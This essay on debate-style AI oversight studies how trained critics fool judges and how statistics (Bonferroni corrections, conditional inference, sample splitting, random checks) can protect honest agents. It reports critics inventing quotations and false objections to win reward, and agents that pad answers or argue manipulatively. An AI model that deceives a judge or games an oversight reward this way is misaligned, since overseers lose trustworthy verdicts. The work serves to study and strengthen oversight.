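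A high honest-rejection rate doesn't necessarily distort training. If all answers to a question face the same penalty, it cancels out when the answers are compared. The training signal weakens as the answers' acceptance rates get closer together, and it disappears if the judge rejects everything. But the penalty does distort training if it is larger for some sound answers than for others. A perfect critic has more false claims to choose from in a longer answer, so the penalty falls more heavily on answers with more evidence.

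The researchers blamed the false objections on two features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for persuading the judge to reject the solution, and it always spoke last. They suggested penalising the critic heavily if the proposer could show that an objection was spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time. They had not tested these changes and did not know whether they would solve the problem or merely lead the critic to subtler tricks.

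The choice of problems may also have contributed. Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could solve most of them before training. A critic given mostly correct solutions has few real errors to find, so it can raise its reward only by inventing some.

The experiments by Kenton and colleagues provide some evidence about what happens when the agent speaks last. With the usual judge, a rebuttal made no difference. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. The critic began to invent quotations or falsely claim that the agent had misread the problem, which easily swayed the judge. Adding a rebuttal made the verdicts more accurate and brought the agent's accuracy close to its level with the stronger judge. However, the agent argued in its rebuttal much as the critic had, using bold type, capital letters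 and accusations against its opponent.

Rewarding a critic for good results instead of for winning does not necessarily make it fairer. *Critique-RL* (2025) based the critic's reward on the agent's answers before and after it revised them in response to the critique. Some critics became more aggressive, persuading the agent to correct more wrong answers but also to abandon more right ones. Critics trained this way got better at recognising either correct or incorrect answers, but worse at recognising the other kind.

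Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the right verdict, whichever side that favoured. Training the model to classify solutions directly showed that it could tell correct ones from incorrect ones. But it learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its verdict.

### Critics that have not been trained to win

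It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from training the critic. The biographies and the code both improved more with a trained critic, and Kenton and colleagues found that a frozen critic was no better than none. But in 2026 the research group Arcadia Alignment found almost no benefit from a stronger critic, using best-of-N selection, a substitute for training that takes less compute.

For each of 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The researchers then simulated a better-trained agent by choosing the solutions that the judge scored highest, and a better-trained critic by choosing the critiques that lowered those scores most. All the critics had instructions never to concede.

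Without a critic, choosing the solutions the judge rated highest made the programs and proofs less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no clear difference to accuracy, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Rebuttals helped with the programs and puzzles but hurt with the proofs. Selection also applies much weaker pressure than training, and it cannot produce a behavior that the original model almost never shows, such as condemning every solution.

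Arcadia Alignment's examples show how the two kinds of loss can overlap. One program was supposed to calculate the average number of random steps needed to visit every point in a network, but its formula was wrong. A weak critique gave 6 as the right answer for a centre point with two neighbours and reported that the formula agreed. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. A stronger critique gave 4 for the same network and reported that the formula had failed, which reduced the judge's estimate to zero.

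The right answer is 5. The first step always reaches one of the neighbours, and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The stronger critique therefore led the judge to the right verdict with a false calculation. A judge that accepts such a calculation without redoing it could just as easily reject a correct program.

How judges treated criticism also mattered in the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which used a critic with no training for the task. In three of five model pairings, adding the critic reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. Most of the critic's mistakes were missed errors rather than invented objections.

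In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and its presence made the judge less careful. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, one judge independently checked the solution 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. It had started summarising the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Its overall accuracy barely changed, because this critic was not rewarded for misleading it.

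## Can the agent protect itself by stating every claim more cautiously?

Agents trained against a critic often drop claims or make them vaguer. Statistics can show how much an honest agent would have to do this before the critic rarely had a false claim to contest.

Stating a lower probability doesn't help the agent under the single-claim rule, because the judge checks only whether the contested claim is false. An agent that says 60% instead of 80% loses just as often. To lose less often, it has to make claims that are less likely to be false. It can widen the range of a numerical claim, such as an estimate of how fast a program runs. A true-or-false claim has no range to widen, so the agent must find more evidence for it, replace it with a weaker claim or leave it out.

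### Covering every choice at once

A confidence interval is a range calculated from data by a method whose ranges contain the true value at a stated rate. Suppose the agent measures the speed of 21 programs and gives a 95% interval for each. If the measurement errors are independent, all 21 intervals contain the true speeds only 34% of the time. In the other 66%, a critic who knows the true speeds can find at least one that doesn't.

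The Bonferroni correction, named after the Italian mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, fixes this in four steps.

1. Decide how often the critic may find a wrong interval. Call this rate *α*, and set it at 5%.
2. Divide *α* by the number of intervals, *m*. With 21 intervals, each may be wrong 0.238% of the time.
3. Calculate every interval at the stricter level, which is 99.762% instead of 95%.
4. Add up the chances of error. The chance that at least one interval is wrong can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, which is *m* × *α*/*m* = *α*.

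The last step works whether or not the errors are independent. If they are, a level of 99.756% would be enough, so the correction makes the intervals only slightly wider than necessary. The excess is larger when errors occur together. If all 21 measurements shared a single error, the ordinary 95% intervals would all be right or all be wrong, and the agent would have no reason to widen them.

The result is simultaneous coverage, which means that all the intervals are correct at once at least 95% of the time. When they are all correct, the one the critic contests is correct too, however the critic chose it. *Post-selection inference for network structure* (Auerbach, Auerbach and McKenzie, 2026) relies on this argument because economists who study groups within a network choose the groups in many different ways, and in extreme cases can't say exactly how. The argument still holds if the person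 choosing has outside information, so it covers a critic that knows more than the agent.

Auerbach and colleagues also explain why nothing weaker than simultaneous coverage protects against every possible selection rule. If the rule is to pick a wrong interval whenever there is one, the chosen interval is correct only when all of them are. A perfect critic follows this rule, so an agent that wants to survive 95% of the time needs all its intervals to be correct at once 95% of the time.

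Their example shows what happens without it. They generated a network in which every pair of members had the same chance of being linked, and a clustering algorithm picked out 12 members as an apparent core. Ordinary 95% intervals put the density of links at 11.4% to 31.1% within the core and 2.1% to 3.3% among the other members, although the true densities are equal.

### The price for numerical claims

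If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, an interval extends *z* × *σ*/√*n* on either side of the estimate, where *σ* is the spread of single measurements, *n* is the number of measurements, and *z* depends on the confidence level. For one interval at 95%, *z* is 1.96. The table shows what is required to keep 95% coverage for all the claims together.

| Number of claims | Multiplier | Width compared with one claim | Data per claim needed to keep the original width |
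|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 3.04 | 1.55 times | 2.4 times |
| 1,000 | 4.06 | 2.07 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000,000 | 5.45 | 2.78 times | 7.7 times |

An agent that had timed each of 21 programs 100 times would need about 240 runs of each. The increase is moderate and grows slowly with the number of claims, because large errors are very rare under a normal distribution. With a million claims, the agent would need less than eight times the original data per claim.

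The intervals have to be much wider only when the number of possible claims is extremely large. For two sets of 100 people, there are about 10⁶⁰ ways to choose a group from each. One method that Auerbach and colleagues propose covers nearly all of these choices with a multiplier of √(1.39(*N*₁ + *N*₂) − 2 ln(*α*/2)), where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of the two sets. For 100 people in each, the multiplier is 16.9, which makes the intervals 8.6 times as wide as usual.

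### The price for true-or-false claims

The agent can't make its inferences about the manuscript more cautious by widening them, because they aren't ranges. For all 21 to be true 95% of the time, each must be true with probability 0.95^(1/21), or 99.76%, but the agent is only 80% sure of each.

The agent could look for more evidence. Suppose it starts with even odds on a claim, and each independent observation favours the claim by 4 to 1. The agent reaches 80% after one observation but needs five to pass 99.76%. For a manuscript more than 500 years old, the other four observations may not be available.

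The agent could also weaken its claims. Suppose it estimates that the binding dates from around 1466, with a standard deviation of 40 years. "The binding was made before 1500" then has an 80% chance of being true. To reach 99.76%, the agent has to say "before 1579". If it weakened all 21 inferences this much, they could all be true of a manuscript written in 1550, so together they would no longer support the conclusion that the manuscript dates from before 1500.

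If the conclusion needs all 21 inferences, it is fair to require each to be 99.76% reliable, because the conclusion is then right only 95% of the time. If the inferences support the conclusion redundantly, this requirement is far stricter than necessary, because the majority verdict is already right 99.9% of the time.

An agent with redundant support can be cautious in a better way, by replacing its 21 separate claims with the single claim that at least 14 of the 21 inferences are true, which has a 96% chance of being right. This keeps the evidence for the conclusion but makes more work for the judge, because the critic has to show that eight inferences are false. It works only if the judge lets the agent decide what counts as one claim. A dishonest agent whose argument needs every step could make the same kind of claim, and the judge would have to notice that 14 true steps were not enough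 to support the conclusion.

Even an agent that meets the 99.76% standard would have trouble proving it. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (Painsky, 2022) describes a rule for estimating the rate of something that has never happened. If a method has made no errors in *n* cases, its error rate is below −ln(*α*)/*n* with confidence 1 − *α*, or below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that a method is right at least 80% of the time therefore takes about 15 cases without an error, but showing that it is right at least 99.76% of the time takes about 1,200. If the agent uses a different method for each of its 21 inferences, the Bonferroni correction applies to the track records too. The limit becomes −ln(*α*/21)/*n*, and each method needs about 2,500 cases without an error.

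### When the critic must contest several claims

Simultaneous coverage protects against even one wrong interval in the set. *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2005) proposed a weaker standard, the false coverage rate, which is the average share of the selected intervals that are wrong. If no intervals are selected, the share counts as zero. Simultaneous coverage guarantees correct coverage on average over the selected intervals, but the reverse is not true (*Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, Benjamini, Hechtlinger and Stark, 2019).

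If someone selects *R* of *m* intervals, the Benjamini-Yekutieli method sets each one at level

1 − *Rα*/*m*

This simple form requires that the estimates be independent or show a certain kind of positive dependence, and that the number of selected intervals, *R*, be stable. *R* is stable if changing the data for one selected interval, while the rule still selects it, could not lower the number selected. If it could, the method replaces *R* with the lowest number that such a change could produce.

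If the supervisor fixes *R* in advance, the guarantee needs neither condition. At level 1 − *Rα*/*m*, at most *Rα* of the *m* intervals are wrong on average. At worst, the critic contests all of those, so on average at most *Rα* of the *R* intervals it contests are wrong, a share of at most *α*. This holds even if the errors are dependent and the critic knows every true value. It also holds for true-or-false claims if each is true with probability at least 1 − *Rα*/*m*.

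The table applies this to 21 claims, with *α* at 5%. The last column assumes independent errors.

| Claims the critic must contest | Level required for each claim | Multiplier | Data compared with uncorrected intervals | Chance that at least one of the 21 claims is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | 3.04 | 2.4 times | 5% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 2.69 | 1.9 times | 14% |
| 7 | 98.3% | 2.39 | 1.5 times | 30% |
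| 14 | 96.7% | 2.13 | 1.2 times | 51% |
| 21 | 95% | 1.96 | 1 | 66% |

A critic that contests one claim forces the agent to apply the full Bonferroni correction, which requires 2.4 times the usual data. If the critic has to contest seven claims, the agent needs only 1.5 times the usual data. But the agent benefits only if its reward depends on the share of contested claims that fail. If the agent still loses the whole reward whenever one of the seven is false, a good critic will win 30% of the time.

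For the agent that is 80% sure of each inference about the manuscript, having the critic contest more claims is not enough by itself, because an average of 20% will be false even if the critic contests all 21. The supervisor would also have to raise *α* to 20%, and then the agent could leave its claims as they are.

The false coverage rate can also be low while every contested claim is wrong. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2024) describes a scientist who tests several vaccines and reports only the intervals that lie entirely above zero. If none of the vaccines works, every reported interval is wrong. The false coverage rate can still be low because in most trials the scientist reports nothing, and those trials count as zero. Similarly, a critic that speaks up only when it has found an error will be right every time, even against an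 agent that meets the standard.

### Critics that choose how many claims to contest

The short proof for a fixed *R* fails if the critic can decide how many claims to contest after seeing the errors. When the selection rule is unknown or the estimates depend on each other in unknown ways, the Benjamini-Yekutieli method divides the permitted error by a further factor of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*. For 21 claims, this factor is about 3.6, so the Bonferroni correction gives narrower intervals if the critic contests three or fewer.

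Xu and colleagues remove the extra factor for intervals based on e-values. An e-value can be thought of as the final wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 euro and bets against a proposed value for some quantity, at odds that would be fair if the value were right. The interval contains every value against which the gambler ends with less than a set amount. For one contested claim out of 21, with *α* at 5%, that amount is 21/0.05, or 420 euros. If the proposed value is right, the gambler's final wealth averages at most 1 euro, so the chance of its reaching 420 euros is at most 1 in 420.

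With *R* contested claims, the amount is *m*/(*Rα*). A wrong interval adds 1/*R* to the share of errors, and an interval is wrong only if the e-value *E* of the true value has reached this amount. In that case *E* × *Rα*/*m* is at least 1, so the interval's contribution to the share is at most

(1/*R*) × *E* × *Rα*/*m* = *Eα*/*m*

The number of contested claims cancels out. Since *E* averages at most 1, each of the *m* intervals contributes at most *α*/*m* on average, so the total is at most *α*. The proof holds regardless of how the critic chooses or how the errors depend on each other. However, the agent would have to calculate its final intervals after learning how many claims the critic had picked.

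But e-value intervals are often wider than the best alternatives. Xu and colleagues give a formula for averages of measurements between −1 and 1, based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. When one claim out of 21 is contested, the e-value interval is about 2% wider than the ordinary Hoeffding interval at the same level. It is at least 24% wider than an interval based on the normal distribution, and more if the measurements vary little. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when the exact distribution is known, the tightest intervals are often not e-value intervals.

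The e-value method's practical gain over the older Benjamini-Yekutieli method, which includes the extra factor, can be small. Xu and colleagues applied both to 263 experiments with changes to Twitter, using a rule based on the company's criteria for launching a change. With *α* at 10%, the e-value method justified launching in 127 experiments, compared with 122 for the older method.

Knowing the selection rule can reduce the extra caution needed much further. Painsky gives the example of 58 new cancer cases among young Māori women in New Zealand in 2006. The health ministry tracked 75 types of cancer, and 38 did not occur. With a Bonferroni correction for 75 types, the limit on the probability of each unseen type is 12.6%. Painsky's method gives 8.9%, however many types exist, because it covers only types that never occurred and uses the fact that the probabilities must add up to 1.

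*Improving the false coverage rate adjusted confidence intervals* (Frostig and Benjamini, 2025) also uses a known selection rule. When researchers select results that pass a threshold in one direction, the new intervals resemble the Benjamini-Yekutieli ones at the inward end and uncorrected ones at the outward end. Neither method helps against a critic that contests whatever is false, because that rule makes simultaneous coverage necessary even though the supervisor knows it.

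### Who benefits from selecting more

Goeman and Solari (2022), in *On Selecting and Conditioning in Multiple Testing and Selective Inference*, conclude that it is best not to use any information from the data to select which hypotheses to test. Some methods first use the data to pick promising hypotheses, then test only those, with error control that accounts for the selection. Goeman and Solari show that for every such method there is another that considers all the hypotheses, keeps the average error rate under the same limit, and rejects at least as many.

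The false coverage rate for confidence intervals has been called "paradoxical" because the more intervals a researcher selects, the narrower each one can be. A researcher who selects everything needs no correction, so anyone who controls the selection has a reason to make it as large as possible.

In oversight, the critic chooses which claims to contest and has the opposite incentive. If one of the agent's 21 claims is false, the failure rate among contested claims is 100% when the critic contests only that claim and less than 5% when it contests all 21. The supervisor therefore has to decide how many claims the critic contests.

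Requiring the critic to contest a fixed fraction of the agent's claims would give the agent a reason to pad its answer. Suppose the agent makes 21 claims, 4 of them false, and the critic must contest a third of the 21. The critic contests 7, including the 4 false ones, so 57% of the contested claims fail. If the agent adds 21 obvious truths, the critic must contest 14, and only 29% fail.

An agent could meet any coverage standard by giving intervals that contain every possible value. Goeman and Solari use such intervals in part of their argument, to extend a method to quantities that nobody selected. These intervals are never wrong but carry no information, so a supervisor who wants useful answers has to reward precision separately.

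### Repeated data and an opponent who knows the answer

The Bonferroni calculation applies exactly to a critic that knows every true value, provided the agent's error rates are accurate. Over many answers, this critic finds no false claim in about 95% of them. In the rest, it finds a false claim and always wins, however carefully the agent worked. This is enough to limit the honest-rejection rate, which is also measured over many answers.

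The comparison with statistics is weaker on where those error rates come from. A statistician can calculate a 99.76% interval from the way the data were sampled, but an AI system that is 99.76% sure of a claim about a manuscript or a software library usually has no such calculation to rely on. A small error in that confidence has a large effect. If each of its 21 claims is really 99% reliable, the critic wins 19% of the time instead of 5%.

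More data does not remove errors that affect every measurement. If the clock that timed the programs runs 2% slow, repeating the measurements narrows the intervals around the wrong values, so a critic with an accurate clock wins more often.

Stating claims more cautiously also doesn't correct the judge's errors. If the judge rejects 5% of true claims and the critic has learned which ones, an agent that makes 21 claims, each 99.76% likely to be true, still loses 68% of the time.

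## Can the judge correct for the critic's choice afterwards?

A supervisor can leave the agent's claims as they are and have the judge allow for how the critic chose. Statisticians have two main ways to correct for this kind of selection. In conditional inference, the judge asks how surprising a bad result is, given that the critic picked the claim because it looked weak. The other way is to have the critic pick a claim using one body of evidence and the judge rule on it using separate evidence.

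### Valid given that someone asked

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2017), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, state the principle behind conditional inference: "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, many research groups each measure a different effect with a standard error of 1, and follow up only measurements above 1 or below −1. The usual test declares an effect real if the measurement is beyond 1.96 in either direction. When there is no effect, this gives a false alarm 5% of the time. That rate rises to 16% among the measurements the groups follow up, because they have already dropped the small ones. Raising the cutoff to 2.41 brings it back to 5%.

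Fithian and colleagues imagine the data arriving in two stages. The analyst first learns only which question was selected using the data, and later learns the actual numbers. What the analyst learns in the first stage can't count as evidence, however surprising it is. By the same reasoning, a judge would give no weight to the fact that a claim looked bad enough to contest, and would rule against the agent only if the claim looks even worse than its selection implies.

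### The slowest of five programs

Suppose the agent claims that each of five programs can handle at least 500 requests per second. It has measured each program's speed with a standard error of 10. The critic contests the program with the lowest measurement, which is 480. The ordinary 95% interval runs from 460.4 to 499.6, so a judge who relied on it would reject the claim.

That interval is not adjusted for how the critic chose. If all five programs are equally fast, the lowest measurement is on average 11.6 below the true speed, and its ordinary interval contains the true speed only 88% of the time. With 21 programs, the interval contains it only 59% of the time.

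Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, describe a correction for the highest of several estimates, and the same method works in reverse for the lowest. The judge treats the measurement as a draw from a normal distribution cut off at the second-lowest measurement, because a higher value would have made another program the lowest. If the program's true speed is *μ*, the standard error is *σ* and the second-lowest measurement is *l*, then

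P(measurement ≤ *x* | it was the lowest) = Φ((*x* − *μ*)/*σ*) / Φ((*l* − *μ*)/*σ*)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. The 95% interval contains every *μ* for which this probability is between 2.5% and 97.5%.

| Second-lowest measurement | Conditional 95% interval for the program measured at 480 |
|---|---|
| 520 | 460.4 to 499.7 |
| 500 | 460.4 to 503.7 |
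| 490 | 460.7 to 519.3 |
| 485 | 461.9 to 554.9 |
| 481 | 469.5 to 849.1 |

If the program is far slower than the others, the correction changes almost nothing and the agent still loses. If the second-lowest measurement is 500 or less, the judge can no longer rule out 500 requests per second, so the claim stands.

The last row looks absurd. A program that really handled 800 requests per second would almost never measure lowest in this group. But when it did, its measurement would probably land just below the second-lowest one, and 480 is just below 481. Once the judge ignores how unlikely the selection was, he or she can't use the measurement to rule out very high speeds.

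### Coverage on average or for each choice

An interval has unconditional coverage if it contains the true value at the stated rate, averaged over everything the critic might have contested. It has conditional coverage if it does so for each possible choice separately:

P(interval contains the true value | the critic contested claim *k*) ≥ 1 − *α*, for every *k*

Conditional coverage guarantees unconditional coverage, but the reverse is not true. Even simultaneous coverage, in which all the intervals are correct at once, doesn't guarantee conditional coverage. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one candidate's true value was four standard errors above the rest, and calculated a 90% interval for whichever candidate measured highest. With a Bonferroni correction, the intervals were right 98.3% of the time overall. They were right practically every time the best candidate won,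 but only 81.1% of the time when another candidate won by luck. Without the correction, the intervals were never right when another candidate won.

Neufeld and colleagues argue that a correction that works only on average is least reliable when it matters most. If a government tests several programmes and adopts the one with the best result, for example, the correction is least reliable when the government has adopted the wrong one. Similarly, for an agent under review, it is least reliable when bad luck has made a sound claim look like the worst one, which is when an honest agent most needs protection.

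Neufeld and colleagues accept that other statisticians may reasonably prefer unconditional coverage. Conditional coverage is sometimes such a strict requirement that we can conclude hardly anything from the data.

### Infinitely wide on average

Very wide intervals like the one in the last row of the table should be expected. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018) proved in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints* that an interval like this has infinite expected width if the selection rule cuts off the distribution on at least one side.

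In the example of the five programs, when the gap between the two lowest measurements is small, halving it roughly doubles the width of the interval and roughly halves the probability of a gap that small. Each halving therefore adds about the same amount to the average width. Because the gap can be halved indefinitely, the average width is infinite.

An interval with infinite expected width can still be short most of the time. But if the five programs are equally fast, the two lowest measurements are within 1 request per second of each other about 11% of the time, and the interval is then at least 380 requests per second wide. With an interval that wide, a judge can't reject the claim even if the program is too slow. A dishonest agent could exploit this by making several claims that look equally weak.

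### Critics whose rule nobody knows

The calculation for the five programs assumes that the critic always contests the lowest measurement. A trained critic does not follow such a simple rule, and its behaviour changes during training.

Xu and colleagues show that no correction can guarantee conditional coverage without some knowledge of the selection rule. In their vaccine example, a stricter confidence level makes the scientist report fewer intervals, but if no vaccine works, every reported interval is still wrong. Any correction fails in the same way against a critic that contests only intervals it knows to be wrong.

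A supervisor might be able to learn the rule by experiment. Liu, Markovic-Voronov and Taylor (2022), in *Black-box Selective Inference via Bootstrapping*, create many altered versions of a dataset by resampling it, run the selection procedure on each, and record whether it makes the same choice. They then train a model, such as a neural network, to predict the probability of that choice from a few summary statistics. Multiplying the normal curve by this probability gives the distribution of the estimate after selection:

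density of *x* given selection ∝ normal density of *x* × P(selection | *x*)

*Inference after black box selection* (2019) takes a similar approach, but shifts the original data along a line instead of resampling it.

Liu and colleagues exclude subjective choices by human researchers, since nobody can rerun a researcher thousands of times. A supervisor can rerun an AI critic, so the method is more promising for oversight than for ordinary science. But the supervisor would have to repeat the work whenever training changed the critic. The method also assumes that the choice depends only on the summary statistics and independent random noise, so it fails if the critic has information about the truth from another source. Program timings are easy to resample, but it is unclear what resampling a manuscript's handwriting would mean.

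*Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) extends conditional inference to algorithms that use earlier results to decide what to measure next. It conditions on the whole process, including the later choice of what to test. The method requires a known algorithm whose decisions break down into piecewise-linear steps, and it would be very hard to describe a language model's choice of objection that way.

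### Keeping some evidence from the critic

Sample splitting works without knowledge of the critic's selection rule. The analyst divides the observations into two independent parts, uses one to choose a question, and uses the other to answer it. Fithian and colleagues note that geneticists routinely use one group of people to look for promising places in the genome and another to confirm them. The critic can choose by any method, because its choice can't depend on the random errors in evidence it hasn't seen.

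If the critic gets a share *δ* of the observations and the judge gets the rest, the judge's interval is 1/√(1 − *δ*) times as wide as one based on all of them. An equal split makes it 1.41 times as wide, so keeping the original width takes twice the data. That doubling is the same for any number of claims, whereas the Bonferroni correction requires more data as the number grows, reaching 2.4 times as much for 21 claims.

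The critic also has less evidence. Suppose one of the five programs is really 20 requests per second slower than the other four. A critic that contests the lowest measurement picks the slow program 79% of the time when it sees all the evidence, and 63% of the time when it sees half.

Data carving, which Fithian and colleagues propose, wastes less data than sample splitting. The critic still chooses from part of the data, but the judge uses all of it and conditions on the choice. Kivaranovic and Leeb (2020), in *A (tight) upper bound for the length of confidence intervals*, proved that the resulting interval is always narrower than the one from sample splitting, so its width can't become infinite. Adding random noise to the data before selection also limits the width. But with either method, the judge still has to know the critic's selection rule.

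Data thinning can split a single measurement into two copies, one for the critic and one for the judge. In the simplest version, the supervisor draws random noise with the same standard error as the measurement, adds it to the critic's copy and subtracts it from the judge's. If the measurement is 480 and the noise is 6, the critic sees 486 and the judge sees 474. Measurement error moves both copies in the same direction, while the noise moves them in opposite directions. For normally distributed measurements, these effects cancel exactly, so the copies are independent. Each copy has half the information in the original measurement, so the judge's interval runs from 446.3 to 501.7.

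Thinning works only if the supervisor knows the type of distribution and, for normal measurements, the size of the error. Neufeld and colleagues tested it on gene activity in 1,000 blood cells of a single type, where they expected no real differences between groups. Thinning still produced too many apparent differences, probably because the data did not follow the assumed distribution.

Thinning also can't be used on a single yes-or-no result, which is what checking a true-or-false claim usually gives. Data fission doesn't require the two parts to be independent. Instead, the judge works out how the second part should be distributed given the first, which is possible for some yes-or-no data. But the calculations can be very difficult, and standard statistical software can't do them.

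### Widening the interval or moving it

The Bonferroni correction widens an interval but keeps it centred on the original estimate. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, point out that an estimate selected for being extreme is biased, so the interval has to be wide enough to make up for the bias. When several programs are equally fast, the bias in the lowest estimate grows with the number of programs, from 11.6 requests per second with five programs to 18.9 with 21.

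Perry and colleagues compared methods that only widen the interval with methods that also move it, under the same selection rule. They also calculated the narrowest interval that widening alone could achieve, which cannot be done in practice because it requires knowing the true values.

- In the first comparison, the task was to estimate the true value of the candidate with the highest measurement after adding random noise. Fission gave much narrower intervals than an existing widening method in every setting they tried, and narrower ones than even the ideal widened interval.
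- In the second, the selection rule picked the variable most strongly related to an outcome, again after adding noise. The conditional intervals were narrower than those of the existing widening method in most settings, but wider than the ideal one.
- In the third, a standard algorithm called the lasso chose which variables to include in a model. A hybrid of conditional and unconditional methods gave narrower intervals than the available widening methods, but the ideal widened interval was narrower still.

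These findings do not contradict Goeman and Solari's result that every method that selects first has an unconditional alternative at least as powerful. Perry and colleagues explain that the alternative may do more than widen the original interval.

The first comparison matters most for a supervisor, because fission conditions on everything the selector saw and so remains valid whatever rule the selector used. The methods that moved the interval in the other two comparisons work only when the selection rule is known.

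### Committing to a challenge before the check

Clinical trials sometimes use what Liu and colleagues call a drop-the-losers design. Researchers compare several treatments, then give the one that did best to new patients. Results from the new patients alone give an unbiased estimate of its effect. Supervisors could treat a critic's challenge the same way.

1. The critic studies the answer, names one claim, and says what check would settle it.
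2. The judge records the challenge, and the critic can't change it.
3. Someone other than the critic carries out the check afresh.
4. The judge rules on the new result alone.

Gathering new evidence on only the contested claim can require much less data than splitting all the evidence. If the agent has run each of 21 programs 100 times, another 100 runs of the contested program add less than 5% to the total.

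Suppose the judge relies on an automatic checker that rejects every false claim but also has an independent 5% chance of rejecting a true claim each time it is run. The critic runs the checker once on each of 21 claims and contests one that the checker rejects. The table shows how often the agent loses if the judge accepts the critic's result, and how often it loses if the judge runs the checker again. In the last row, the critic instead recognises every false claim and contests nothing if there are none.

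| Basis for the verdict | Agent's claims each true with probability 99% | 80% |
|---|---|---|
| The critic's own run of the checker | 72% | 99.7% |
| A fresh run | 15% | 84% |
| A fresh run, with a critic that recognises every false claim | 19% | 99.1% |

For the agent with 99% claims, most of the rejections the critic finds are false alarms, and a fresh run removes nearly all of them. The agent with 80% claims gains much less, and nearly all of that gain disappears if the critic can recognise which claims are false.

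If the checker misreads a certain notation every time, a fresh run repeats the mistake, and the judge needs a different kind of evidence.

### Errors that are real

Fresh evidence removes the bias that arises when noise happens to look like an error, but it doesn't help when the claim is actually false. In the debate over the pull request, the judge will get the same answer however often it looks up the library's version. Similarly, if the critic has found a false inference about the manuscript, a careful new examination will only confirm that the critic was right.

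To treat the honest agent fairly in these cases, the judge has to consider how much the conclusion depended on the false claim and how the critic found that claim. Suppose the dating needs at least 15 of the 21 inferences to be true, and the critic has shown that one is false. If the judge had picked that inference at random, the chance that the dating was wrong would be 20%. But the critic examined all 21 and was almost certain to find a false one, so if it picked at random among the false ones, the chance is only 11.0%, compared with 10.9% before the challenge. To calculate this, the judge has to know that the dating needs 15 true inferences.

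## Would random checks or payment by stated odds do better?

A supervisor who doesn't know how the critic chooses claims, or how much the conclusion depends on each one, can take the choice away from the critic. The supervisor can do this by checking claims at random or by paying the agent according to the probabilities it states. Another option is to let the critic choose but charge for the choice.

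### Ten inferences drawn at random

For the manuscript, the supervisor might draw 10 of the 21 inferences at random and reject the answer if four or more are false. The calibrated agent averages two false inferences among the ten, and the supervisor rejects its answer 12% of the time, compared with 99% under the single-claim rule. The careless agent, whose inferences are as likely to be false as true, averages five false inferences and still passes 17% of the time.

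That 17% is less alarming than it looks because most of the answers that pass have correct conclusions. The careless agent's conclusion is right half the time, and only 3% of its wrong conclusions pass.

The verdict also becomes informative. The careless agent is now 6.9 times as likely to be rejected as the calibrated one, compared with 1.01 times under the single-claim rule. A judge who began with even odds would be 87% sure that a rejected agent was careless.

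| Inferences checked | False inferences needed to reject | Calibrated agent loses | Careless agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 26% | 19% |
| 10 | 4 | 12% | 17% |
| 21 | 8 | 4% | 9% |

Random checks protect the honest agent only if the supervisor also sets a limit on false inferences that allows for honest mistakes. If the supervisor checked ten random inferences and rejected the answer over a single false one, the calibrated agent would lose 89% of the time.

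The agent also must not be able to predict the sample, or it will be careful only about the claims in it. *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking that a company trained an AI model as promised, draws its sample only after the company commits to its evidence. The draw depends partly on a public random number generated after that commitment. A training program can get the same protection more simply by drawing the sample after the agent submits its answer.

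### The flaw that nobody samples

If one claim among 100 is fatally wrong, five random checks find it only 5% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, the supervisor has to check 95 claims.

Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate how much a reader should trust a text that has passed a partial check. If a text has *n* claims, *f* of them false, and the supervisor checks *b* at random, the chance of missing every false claim is

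P(pass) = C(*n* − *f*, *b*) / C(*n*, *b*)

where C(*n*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from *n*. With two false claims and five checks, a text of 10 claims passes 22% of the time and a text of 80 claims passes 88% of the time. If half of all texts contain no false claims, a pass raises the probability that a text is free of them from 50% to 82% for the short text, but only to 53% for the long one. Raising it to 90% takes 7 checks for the short text and 53 for the long one.

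Bańka and Chudziak confirmed these figures on texts they assembled from fact-checking datasets, using the datasets' own labels as a perfect checker. Their experiments therefore test the arithmetic, not how errors occur in real AI writing. They also count a text as reliable only if it has no false claims, which is a stricter standard than an honest agent needs.

Random checks also reward padding, which doesn't work against a critic. If the careless agent adds 21 obvious truths to its 21 coin flips, and the supervisor still draws ten claims and rejects if at least four are false, the agent's chance of passing rises from 17% to 78%.

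The problem is much worse in a recursive debate. If each claim splits into *q* subclaims and the debate continues for *d* levels, a random path reaches a single false claim at the bottom with probability 1/*q*ᵈ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that training would need about *q*ᵈ debates to include one in which the critic catches the flaw. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is a million debates.

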